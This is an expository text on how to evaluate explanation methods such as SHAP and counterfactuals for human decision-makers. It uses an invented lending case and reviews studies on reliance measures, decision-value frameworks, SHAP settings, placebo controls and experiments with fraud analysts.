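The agreement and switch fractions measure how much people rely on a model, but not whether they should. Weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a measure for numerical estimates, has the same limitation. Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk at 0.4, sees the model's estimate of 0.8 and settles on 0.6. The officer has moved halfway toward the model's estimate, which is good if that estimate is right but not if it is wrong because a clerk mistyped the salary.

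Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the two relative measures in the table. Each person first decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again:

relative AI reliance = (first wrong, advice right, finally right) / (first wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (first right, advice wrong, finally right) / (first right, advice wrong)

Suppose that in the invented case an officer is wrong at first and the model is right on 20 files, and the officer switches to the model's answer on 12 of them. Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. On 10 other files the officer is right at first and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the original answer on 4, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. A placebo chart that persuaded the officer to always accept the model's answer would raise relative AI reliance to 1 and lower relative self-reliance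 to 0, so reporting only the first measure would make the placebo look like a complete success.

Real explanations can do well on one measure of reliance and poorly on another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

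Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that LIME identified as important. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). The reported figures are also consistent with a fall in self-reliance of about ten points, as large as the gain in AI reliance, so Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people did not simply follow the AI more often is too strong. Neither group met their stricter standard, which counts reliance as appropriate only if people with AI advice outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

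These measures have two drawbacks for the lender. They need a first decision made without the model, and asking for one can change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did best when they had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Officers who normally see the predicted risk as soon as they open a file might therefore look more careful in the test than they are at work.

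The formulas also leave out every case in which the person and the model agree at first. If a file still lists a repaid loan as open, both the officer and the model may wrongly reject the application. An explanation that drew the officer's attention to the loan, and so led the officer to reverse the rejection, would do what the lender wants, but neither measure would count it. The lender should count these corrected decisions separately.

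### What an explanation could be worth

Reliance measures treat all mistakes alike, but a lender loses more by approving a loan that goes unpaid than by refusing one that would have been repaid. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, instead scores decisions according to their consequences. It first defines a decision task, which consists of the unknown facts that matter, the available actions, a score for each combination of fact and action, and data on how those facts relate to the information people have.

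In the invented case, the unknown fact is whether an applicant will repay. Granting a loan scores +1 if they do and −2 if they don't, and refusing scores 0. 70% of applicants would repay. With no information about individuals, the best policy is to lend to everyone, for an average score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10.

Suppose the application's features divide applicants into two halves, one that repays 90% of its loans and one that repays 50%. A loan to someone in the reliable half scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 on average, and a loan to someone in the other half scores 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.50. The best policy is to lend only to the reliable half, which gives 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 per applicant.

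In general, the best achievable score with some information V is

R(V) = average over v of [ highest expected score of any action, given v ]

This is the score of an ideal reasoner, who knows how information and outcomes are related and always picks the best action. Guo and colleagues use it to define two of their three values:

- **Theoretic value** = R(features) − R(nothing). This is the most that knowing about individual cases could add to the best fixed policy. For the lender it is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.
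- **Human-complementary value** = R(features and people's decisions) − R(people's decisions). This is what the features could add to the information that people's own judgements already contain.
- **Behavioural value** = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it. In both conditions people see the features and the model's prediction. Unlike the other two, this value can be negative.

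The human-complementary value starts from the score an ideal reasoner could get using people's decisions, not from people's own score. If officers granted half the loans by tossing a coin, they would score 0.05. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions would recognize that they were uninformative, lend to everyone and score 0.10. Seeing the features as well would then add 0.25 to the ideal reasoner's score.

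The invented officers do better than that. They score 0.20 without an explanation, whether or not they see the model's prediction. Suppose they grant every loan in the reliable half and 60% of those in the other half. An ideal reasoner who saw only these decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

Guo and colleagues recommend calculating both values before building a screen or recruiting an officer. If either is close to zero, there is little for an explanation to improve, and researchers would learn nothing about the explainer from a study that found no effect. The scores have to be realistic, though. If an unpaid loan cost the lender 1 instead of 2, lending to everyone would score 0.40, the same as the best policy that used the features, so the theoretic value would be zero. Where the right scores are uncertain, Guo and colleagues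 suggest calculating the value under a range of scores and reporting the lowest result.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Neither of the first two values includes the explanation itself, because an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. This result looks damaging to the whole field.

An explainer such as SHAP calculates its explanation from the features and the prediction. Those inputs determine the explanation, so for an ideal reasoner who already has them, it can't change the probability that the applicant will repay. The best action and the score therefore stay the same too. By the same reasoning, the prediction doesn't help an ideal reasoner who already has the features.

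Explanations can therefore benefit real people only where they fail to make full use of the information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe two such failures. Some people misjudge what the features imply, and a chart may make the implications easier to see. Others judge the chances well but choose badly, perhaps because they are rushed, and comparing the explanation with their own view may help them decide whether to accept the prediction. A developer should be able to say which failure the new explainer is supposed to correct. For example, a lender can check the claim that officers overlook the debt field when the income is low, and that claim suggests what the explanation should show.

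*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the prediction. Guo and colleagues accept this for people who know nothing about how features relate to outcomes, since such people have no basis for judging either the prediction or its explanation. But an experienced officer has some basis for judging them, and can benefit from an explanation even if it doesn't prove the prediction correct.

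The result is less relevant to rejected applicants. Unlike an ideal reasoner, they don't know how features, predictions and outcomes are related across the whole population. They know only their own application and its rejection, so a true sentence about debt can give them information they could not have worked out themselves.

### The medical example and the lender's result

Guo and colleagues apply the framework to a medical decision using public hospital data. The unknown fact is whether a patient has a heart problem, which the researchers determine from blood tests. The action is whether to order a biopsy, and the information is a chest X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation, such as a SHAP map or a similar X-ray. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, so the ideal reasoner orders a biopsy whenever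 the probability of illness exceeds that amount.

To find out what doctors already knew, the researchers inferred biopsy decisions from radiology reports, using a rule-based program that checked eight findings, such as fluid in the lungs. They did not observe any actual decisions, and no doctor saw an explanation. The example can therefore provide an estimate of the room for improvement, but it can't show that SHAP or any other explainer would help a doctor achieve that improvement.

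An earlier version of the paper illustrates this more simply with house prices. Knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material was worth 24.2% in average percentage error to an ideal reasoner who otherwise knew only the general spread of prices, but only 9% to one who already had people's estimates. Those estimates already contained most of the information the features could add.

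The invented lender then measures the behavioural value. Its officers score 0.20 without an explanation, which is 0.15 below the best achievable score.

| Officers see (invented case) | Average score | Behavioural value | Share of the 0.15 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and prediction only | 0.20 | | |
| The same, with SHAP | 0.22 | 0.02 | 13% |
| The same, with the counterfactual explainer | 0.26 | 0.06 | 40% |

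The gap makes these small numbers easier to interpret. The counterfactual explainer produces three times as much improvement as SHAP but leaves 60% of the possible improvement unrealised, so the lender might gain more from redesigning the screen or training its officers than from looking for a third explainer. If officers still grant every loan in the reliable half, the scores mean that they grant 52% of the risky loans with SHAP and 36% with the counterfactual explainer, down from 60%. Other mixtures of mistakes would give the same averages, so it is useful to report the reliance measures as well.

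The best achievable score is an estimate. Real applications have so many features that hardly any two are alike, so an ideal reasoner who had seen each combination once would remember the outcome and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the resulting policy works almost as well on fresh data, though a different grouping could change the gap. People can beat the "best" score if they have information that the features leave out, such as a payslip or a phone call to the applicant.

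That matters here because the officers' interpretive task is to use payslips to find wrong records. The framework still fits if the lender takes the unknown fact and the actions from the officers' task statement instead of from loan repayment. The lender then needs to assign scores for catching an error, missing one and sending back a correct file. The average of those scores would be a better main measure than loan profits, which depend on many things besides the explanation.

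### Tasks with no agreed right answer

These measures all require someone to know what the right decision was. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly for classification tasks with fixed answers. Guo and colleagues concede that their framework is less suited to decisions such as which unusual start-up to back, where past data may be a poor guide.

It is harder to measure whether a reason is acceptable. Suppose the lender's model gives applicants lower scores if they recently changed jobs. One officer thinks this is prudent, and another thinks it punishes people who left a bad employer. Repayment records can show whether a recent job change predicts default, but they can't settle that disagreement.

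A reader's comment on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a loan officer who learns from an explanation that a model rejected an applicant because being trans makes their job less secure, and grants the loan anyway. If decisions are scored by repayment, the explanation may have made this one worse. Hullman replied that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the score leaves out something that matters. The lender could add a penalty for rejections on unfair grounds, but it would first have to decide which grounds are unfair, which is the question this case raises.

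Researchers who study such decisions tend to measure something other than correctness. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose between AI advisers for personal and moral advice when the advisers share their conclusions or values to different degrees. For the lender, such a measure would favour explanations that agree with what officers already believe. The lender could instead ask a panel to judge the reasons and count how often officers agree with the panel's majority, as long as it reported the result as agreement rather than accuracy.

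Some parts of the problem do have right answers. The lender can check whether an officer or applicant correctly identifies the reason the model used, and whether applicants with grounds for a challenge make one. The lender, its regulator and sometimes a court must decide whether that reason is good enough to refuse someone a loan, and an explainer's score should not depend on their judgement.

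## Setting up SHAP and the other conditions for a fair comparison

The invented officers scored 0.22 with SHAP and 0.26 with the counterfactual explainer, but this comparison applies only to the SHAP chart the lender used. Different background data, a different way of filling in absent features or a different number of bars would have produced a different chart. A developer who wants a new explainer to win can choose a version of SHAP that suits the task badly, even if all the calculations are correct.

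### Background data

The background data determine whom SHAP compares the applicant with. The lender's original background data represented all applicants, of whom half had high debt and a fifth had low income. Suppose the lender uses only the applicants it approved. It approves predicted risks below 0.25, and its model gives such low risks only to people with low debt. Nobody in the new background data therefore has high debt, while a fifth still have low income. For the same applicant and the same model, the coalition values become:

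- **Nothing known.** Debt is low in every background case, so the average prediction is 0.20.
- **Income known.** Debt is still always low, and the model then ignores income: 0.20.
- **Debt known.** Debt is high, and income is low in a fifth of the cases: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.
- **Both known.** 0.80, as before.

If income is revealed first, it does not change the prediction, and debt then changes it by 0.60. If debt is revealed first, it changes the prediction by 0.20, and income then changes it by 0.40. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 0.20 and debt gets 0.40. With all applicants as background data, income got 0.30 and debt got 0.20, so the ranking has reversed.

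Both charts are correct. No approved applicant has high debt, so next to them this applicant's debt stands out more than their income.

*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice of background data as minor, because using the training data or the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. It adds that heavily skewed background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations. The lender's reversal fits this account, because approved applicants are a skewed selection. The lender needs to consider which population to compare applicants with, but the choice among large, representative sets of records from that population matters much less.

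### How SHAP fills in absent features

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the strengths and weaknesses of the main methods. Using one fixed reference case takes little computation, but loan data rarely contain a neutral applicant to serve as the reference. Marginal methods draw values for the unknown features from real cases, without regard to the known features. This isolates the model's response to each feature but can create combinations that never occur. Conditional methods draw from cases that resemble the applicant on the known features, which is more realistic but hard to do with many features. Counterfactual methods take the values from a case with a different prediction. Finding such a case is slow, and the result depends on how the software measures similarity.

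| What SHAP substitutes (invented case) | Starting prediction | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from all applicants | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Values from approved applicants | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Values of one applicant with high income and low debt | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Values from the counterfactual (same income, low debt) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The chart in the last row contains nearly the same information as the sentence "with less debt, this application would have had a low predicted risk". If the lender used this chart, the two explainers would hardly differ in content, and neither would give officers a reason to check a mistyped salary.

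Conditional SHAP has no separate row because income and debt are independent in the invented data, so its values are the same as those in the first row. If everyone with a low income had high debt and the overall shares stayed the same, the two methods would differ. Marginal SHAP would give income 0.275 and debt 0.175, partly because it runs the model on low earners with low debt, who wouldn't exist. Conditional SHAP would give income 0.375 and debt 0.075, because a low income would also imply high debt. Its bar for debt would be less than half as long as marginal SHAP's, even though paying off the debt would still cut the predicted risk from 0.8 to 0.2.

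### Scale, grouping and number of bars

Many models first compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and SHAP can explain either that score or the probability. In log-odds, the applicant's original SHAP values would be about 1.34 for income and 0.94 for debt. An officer can read a probability value of 0.30 as thirty percentage points but can't read 1.34 in log-odds that way. The lender should use probabilities unless it has a reason not to, especially if the rival explainer's sentences are about predicted risk.

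Closely related columns also cause problems. A model may store an applicant's occupation as a series of yes-or-no columns, one per occupation. If SHAP treats each column as a separate feature, it can create applicants with two occupations or none, and it splits the credit for occupation across several small bars. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by applying SHAP to the original feature, before it is split into columns. The lender could likewise group monthly salary with annual income. Otherwise each might get about half of income's 0.30, and debt would move to the top of the chart without any change in what the model does.

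The number of bars on the chart also matters. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed responses and left users less satisfied. But a four-bar chart won't show an officer a wrong record that ranks fifth. The lender can check this without any officers by counting how often the chart includes the wrong field in files with known errors.

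### Charts that change from run to run

Even with these choices settled, SHAP can give different explanations for the same applicant from one run to the next, because most versions sample background cases at random, and often coalitions too. Hwang and colleagues call this disagreement explanation multiplicity. They explained each prediction five times with 100 background cases, a number common in SHAP's official documentation, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table gives their results for one type of neural network.

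| Dataset | People | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | People whose top feature changed at least once | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

One German Credit applicant had a 0.94 predicted probability of being a bad risk. The three main reasons were loan amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another. Over five runs, existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

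The SHAP values moved little, but many features had such similar values that small fluctuations were enough to change their order. A bar chart at least shows the reader when two features are nearly tied, whereas a letter that lists three "main reasons" does not.

Increasing the sample to 1,600 background cases reduced the share of pairs with different top threes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. A common shortcut, using K-Means to summarise the data as 100 representative points, made the runs agree much better with one another. But the resulting top three differed from those calculated with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Consistent charts therefore don't prove that the lender has the chart it intended.

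Hwang and colleagues couldn't fully control the random choice of coalitions, so they can't say how much of the disagreement comes from the background sample alone. A lender whose model consists of decision trees can use Tree SHAP, which doesn't sample coalitions, but the lender still has to choose background cases.

In a study, the lender has time to calculate SHAP values carefully. One run for 9,000 people took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. If 1,600 background cases take sixteen times as long as 100, charts for a hundred loan files would take under five hours. The lender should repeat the calculation a few times, check that the main bars stay in the same order, and save one chart per file so that every officer sees the same one. Fixing the random seed would also make the chart repeatable, but the chart would still depend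 on whichever sample was drawn first.

### Choosing the settings before the study

The task statements help narrow the choice, because officers have to find out whether a prediction rests on a wrong record. A mistyped salary will often be far from what most applicants earn, so comparing the file with all applicants should help the error stand out. Marginal SHAP suits this task better than conditional SHAP, which can give a field a long bar merely because it is correlated with another field.

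Rejected applicants need a change that brings their risk below the limit, so comparing them with approved applicants or with a counterfactual makes more sense. The lender may therefore need different SHAP charts for officers and applicants, and could find that the new explainer beats one chart but not the other.

These are guesses about what will help, and the lender can test them on a few files that it won't use in the study. It should then write down the background data, the method for absent features, the scale, the groups, and the number of bars and runs before it sees any results. If the new explainer's developers have tried six wordings of their sentence, someone should put the same effort into SHAP, ideally a colleague who expects SHAP to win.

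The lender could test the new explainer against its current chart. That would be a fair way to decide whether to replace the chart, but it wouldn't show that the new explainer is better than SHAP, because SHAP might have done as well with better-chosen background data.

### Separating content from presentation

The lender's comparison is also flawed because it presents SHAP as a bar chart and the counterfactual explanation as a sentence. Officers might do better with the sentence merely because they prefer reading sentences. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts on explanations under European data protection law, participants found the design of the SHAP plot confusing, and one said they usually understood text better than plots.

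Published comparisons often change an explanation's content along with its format. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) compared SHAP plots with stories about a model's decisions. For questions about why a different decision wasn't made, 80.3% of respondents found the stories coherent, compared with 66.0% for the plots. But the stories also supplied context that the plots lacked, so we can't tell whether the prose or the extra content made the difference. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) kept the SHAP chart and added either plain or contextual text to it, which better isolates the effect of the text. However, its survey measured whether people felt they understood, without testing their understanding.

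*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) came closer to separating content from format. It compared SHAP charts with another attribution method, Occlusion-1, which some participants saw as charts and others as text. It did not include a text version of SHAP, and its general test of content compared SHAP with both forms of Occlusion-1 combined, so a difference in that test could have come from the format.

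A two-by-two design fills in the missing combination. Each explainer appears in both formats, as in this example for the invented applicant:

| | Chart | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A bar of 0.30 for income and one of 0.20 for debt | "Compared with the average applicant, low income adds 30 points to the predicted risk and high debt adds 20." |
| Counterfactual | A bar of 0.80 for the current risk and one of 0.20 for the risk with low debt | "With low debt, the predicted risk would be 20% instead of 80%." |

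Suppose the lender runs all four versions and gets these scores, two of which it already had:

| Average score (invented case) | Chart | Prose | Gain from prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Counterfactual | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Gain from counterfactual content | 0.01 | 0.01 | |

The counterfactual sentence beat the SHAP chart by 0.04, but 0.03 of that came from the prose, so the lender could get most of the benefit by putting its SHAP values into sentences. The gains from prose and counterfactuals might not simply add together. If counterfactuals helped only in prose, for example, scores would differ between the two sentences but not between the two charts, and the lender would have to judge each combination separately.

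Testing four versions takes more officers than testing two. A lender that can't spare them could show both explainers' output in prose without charts, which would isolate the effect of the content but not measure the effect of the format. Either way, the versions should be similar in length, appear in the same place on the screen and round numbers the same way.

### Equal training and explanation cards

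The officers once had half an hour of training on the SHAP chart and have used it ever since. If they first see the counterfactual explainer in the study, they may do worse with it, or read it more attentively, only because it is new. Both groups should therefore get new training of the same length, with the same number of practice files and the correct answers afterwards. The lender could then use a check from the 2024 study of content and format, in which participants chose the correct description of an explanation from four options. An officer who fails this check has not understood the explanation, so their result provides little evidence about whether understanding it would help.

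For the content of that training, a recent proposal is useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to attach a card to each explanation that states which conclusions it supports. Their SHAP example is a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions, none of which is safe:

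- **Similar patients have similar SHAP values.** In one model, most patients of about 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, even patients of nearly the same age had values on both sides of zero.
- **This patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53**, because 53-year-olds have a SHAP value of about zero.
- **Predicted risk rises with age**, because the SHAP values for age do.

The last two conclusions hold if the model is additive, meaning its output is the sum of a separate effect for each feature. Otherwise, a change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features. Günther and colleagues show an example where increasing one patient's age lowers the prediction, even though SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients.

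The lender's model isn't additive either. With all applicants as background data, an applicant with low income and low debt gets a SHAP value of 0.10 for income, although a higher income wouldn't change their prediction. If their debt were high, the same income would get 0.30.

The proposed card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. Two dotted lines around them mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the software varies each patient's age. The doctor should read the plot as the approximate effect of age only if the lines are close together. The card also gives the patient's predicted score, 0.565, with a note that any positive score counts as sick, which might stop a doctor from reading it as a 56.5% chance of disease.

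A counterfactual also needs a card. In the researchers' loan example, the counterfactual is that the applicant should raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this still holds if savings are higher, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. The software read these conditions off a single decision tree, which is easy to do, but they would be much harder to establish for a model that combines hundreds of trees.

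Günther and colleagues leave user tests of the cards to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards prevent these mistakes or just give people more to read. They admit that the SHAP card is more technical than the counterfactual one. If the lender uses cards, it should provide them for both explainers, since otherwise it would be testing the card along with the explainer. A simpler option is to cover the likely misreadings of both explainers in the training.

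### What the other conditions rule out

A comparison between two explainers can't show whether either is better than no explainer. The lender therefore needs more conditions, each of which adds something to the officers' screen.

| Officers see | What the condition makes it possible to find out |
|---|---|
| Case data only | How well officers do without the model |
| Case data and predicted risk | Whether the model helps, before anyone explains it |
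| The same, with a placebo explanation | Whether having something to read changes decisions |
| The same, with SHAP | Whether SHAP's information about the model helps |
| The same, with the new explainer | Whether it helps more than SHAP |

Studies that skip the second condition may attribute the model's contribution to the explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which people and AI together did better than the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing how confident the model was, and they made people more likely to accept the model's decisions even when these were wrong.

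The placebo condition matters because any explanation, whatever its content, may make people pay more attention to the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls such a control critical and notes that earlier studies lacked it. Its experiments on image classifiers used maps of the eye-catching parts of a picture as placebos, since these look like explanations but don't depend on the model. The lender could draw bars showing how far each of the applicant's figures is from the average. As a placebo for the sentence, it could use "the predicted risk takes the applicant's income and debt into account", which is true but gives an officer no new information.

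The bars might help officers catch mistyped salaries. They would still be a valid placebo, since they contain no information about the model, and the lender would have learned that its officers don't need that information for this task.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) built up its conditions in a similar way for forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, language models acting as judges had to estimate how large the forecast's error was. They were right 35.8% of the time with the basic data, 41.7% with SHAP values and performance figures added, and 39.2% when they also had a written account of both. None of these differences was statistically significant. A placebo experiment suggested that the mere presence of text raised the judges' confidence. Results from language models are no guide to how loan officers would perform, but one precaution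 in the study is useful here. The researchers never showed the written account without the figures it was based on, because the account would have revealed some of them. The lender's sentences, too, should contain no facts about the model's accuracy that the chart leaves out.

Two experiments with people show what a placebo can add. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers solved chess puzzles involving forks and pins, two common attacking tactics. They did up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles without help. During practice, everyone who made a mistake saw the recommended move. One group saw nothing else, one also got placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and one also got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People scored higher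 if they needed fewer moves and less time.

| Group | People in the test | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.024). With only that result, and no test or actionable group, researchers could have concluded that the empty explanations worked. In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group without explanations. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected even placebo explanations to satisfy people more than none.

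The evidence is fairly weak because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. Excluding so many attempts can distort a comparison.

Their follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), is stronger. It divided 189 people equally into the same three groups and asked them to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the American state pension. In the test, the actionable group was wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The advantage over the placebo was clear (p = 0.0025), but the one over no explanation was less certain (p = 0.073). An equivalence test found that the average errors of the placebo and no-explanation groups differed by less than half a year. Yet people were about equally satisfied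 with the agent whether its explanations were actionable or placebos.

In both experiments, researchers wrote explanations to teach people a skill, then removed the explanations for the test. Loan officers would keep theirs, so the size of these effects may not carry over. In the chess study, each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen, so the group without explanations had fewer interruptions, which may be why it was no less satisfied. If the lender's explanations take a moment to appear, officers in the other conditions should have to wait just as long.

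## Running a controlled comparison with practitioners

The lender now has its SHAP charts, counterfactual sentences and placebos, and needs officers to try them out. In a controlled comparison, officers do the same task under different conditions, and the lender randomly assigns the files they see under each condition. Any difference in their results then comes from either the conditions or chance, and the lender can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

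The lender should start with a hypothesis that the results could contradict. In the invented case, the hypothesis is that officers will judge more files correctly (catching wrong records and accepting correct files) with the counterfactual explainer than with SHAP. The lender also decides that five percentage points is the smallest gain that would justify replacing SHAP.

### Fraud analysts and three explainers

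Researchers have run a comparison like this twice with the same three professional fraud analysts, changing the design between experiments. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first, which used past transactions from an online retailer whose model gives each payment a risk score. The experiment included only payments with middling scores, because those are the only ones the retailer's analysts review. The researchers knew which payments had been fraudulent and chose a sample that was half fraudulent.

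The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the score too, and finally an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed six features in the same layout and colours, so presentation could not give any explainer an advantage.

| Analysts saw | Decisions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
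|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| The same, with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score lowered their accuracy by 11 points, almost to the 50% that guessing would give. This drop (p = 0.08) is significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen. They suggest the score was unhelpful because the model was unsure about all of these payments.

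Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the explanation stage to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. For SHAP, a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% interval from about zero to 18 points, so the explanations could have been useless or very useful.

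The stages also came in a fixed order, so analysts had already practised on 200 transactions by the time they saw the score. This practice could account for some of the increase in speed.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) redesigned the experiment to be more like the analysts' normal work. Their team included several of the earlier researchers.

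| | 2021 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and similar rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant details |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
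| Questions after each decision | About explanations only | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The new main measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value. This combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, which the researchers valued at three times the current one (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, because the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and may attract more fraud.

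| Analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
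| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| The same, with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

Accuracy would have been a poor main measure. Since only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the study's analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have produced a regret of about 13%, worse than any result in the table.

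No explainer significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts by 16 seconds per decision (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). These times include an assumed ten minutes for each escalation, which accounts for about 6 of SHAP's 16 extra seconds. The same assumption accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved compared with data alone, so a lender whose senior staff handled escalations faster would see a much smaller saving.

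With real explanations, analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone. They could also tell that the placebos were poor, rating the information on those screens much lower. Yet their decisions were about as good with placebos as with real explanations. Analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so by the time they saw the placebos, they may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help.

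Because the share of fraud was realistic, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 27 points lower with SHAP to 5 points higher. We therefore learn little from the experiment about whether SHAP made analysts miss more fraud, the most expensive kind of mistake.

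### How the conclusions changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of Jesus and colleagues in 2021. They write that the earlier study attributed a significant increase in accuracy to the explainers, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant. The two experiments agree on the lender's main question, since neither found that explanations significantly improved decisions once analysts had the score.

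The score itself lowered accuracy in 2021 but raised it by almost six points in 2024 (p = 0.03), without clearly reducing regret. The explanations had seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy in 2021 while adding little time, but in 2024 they made analysts slower and no more accurate.

The different share of fraud doesn't fully explain this. In a sample that was half fraudulent, analysts who caught fraud and approved legitimate purchases at the 2024 rates would have been about 69% accurate with the score and 64% with SHAP. In 2021, accuracy was 51% with the score and 60% with SHAP. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered, and part of the reversal may be chance.

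Amarasinghe and colleagues also fitted regression models of decision time that allowed for differences between the analysts and between transaction values. The estimated effects of the score, SHAP and TreeInterpreter hardly changed, so one unusual analyst is less likely to have produced the results. But results from three analysts can't show how analysts elsewhere would respond. The retailer had no other analysts available, so the sample was better suited to the retailer's own decision than to a general claim about SHAP.

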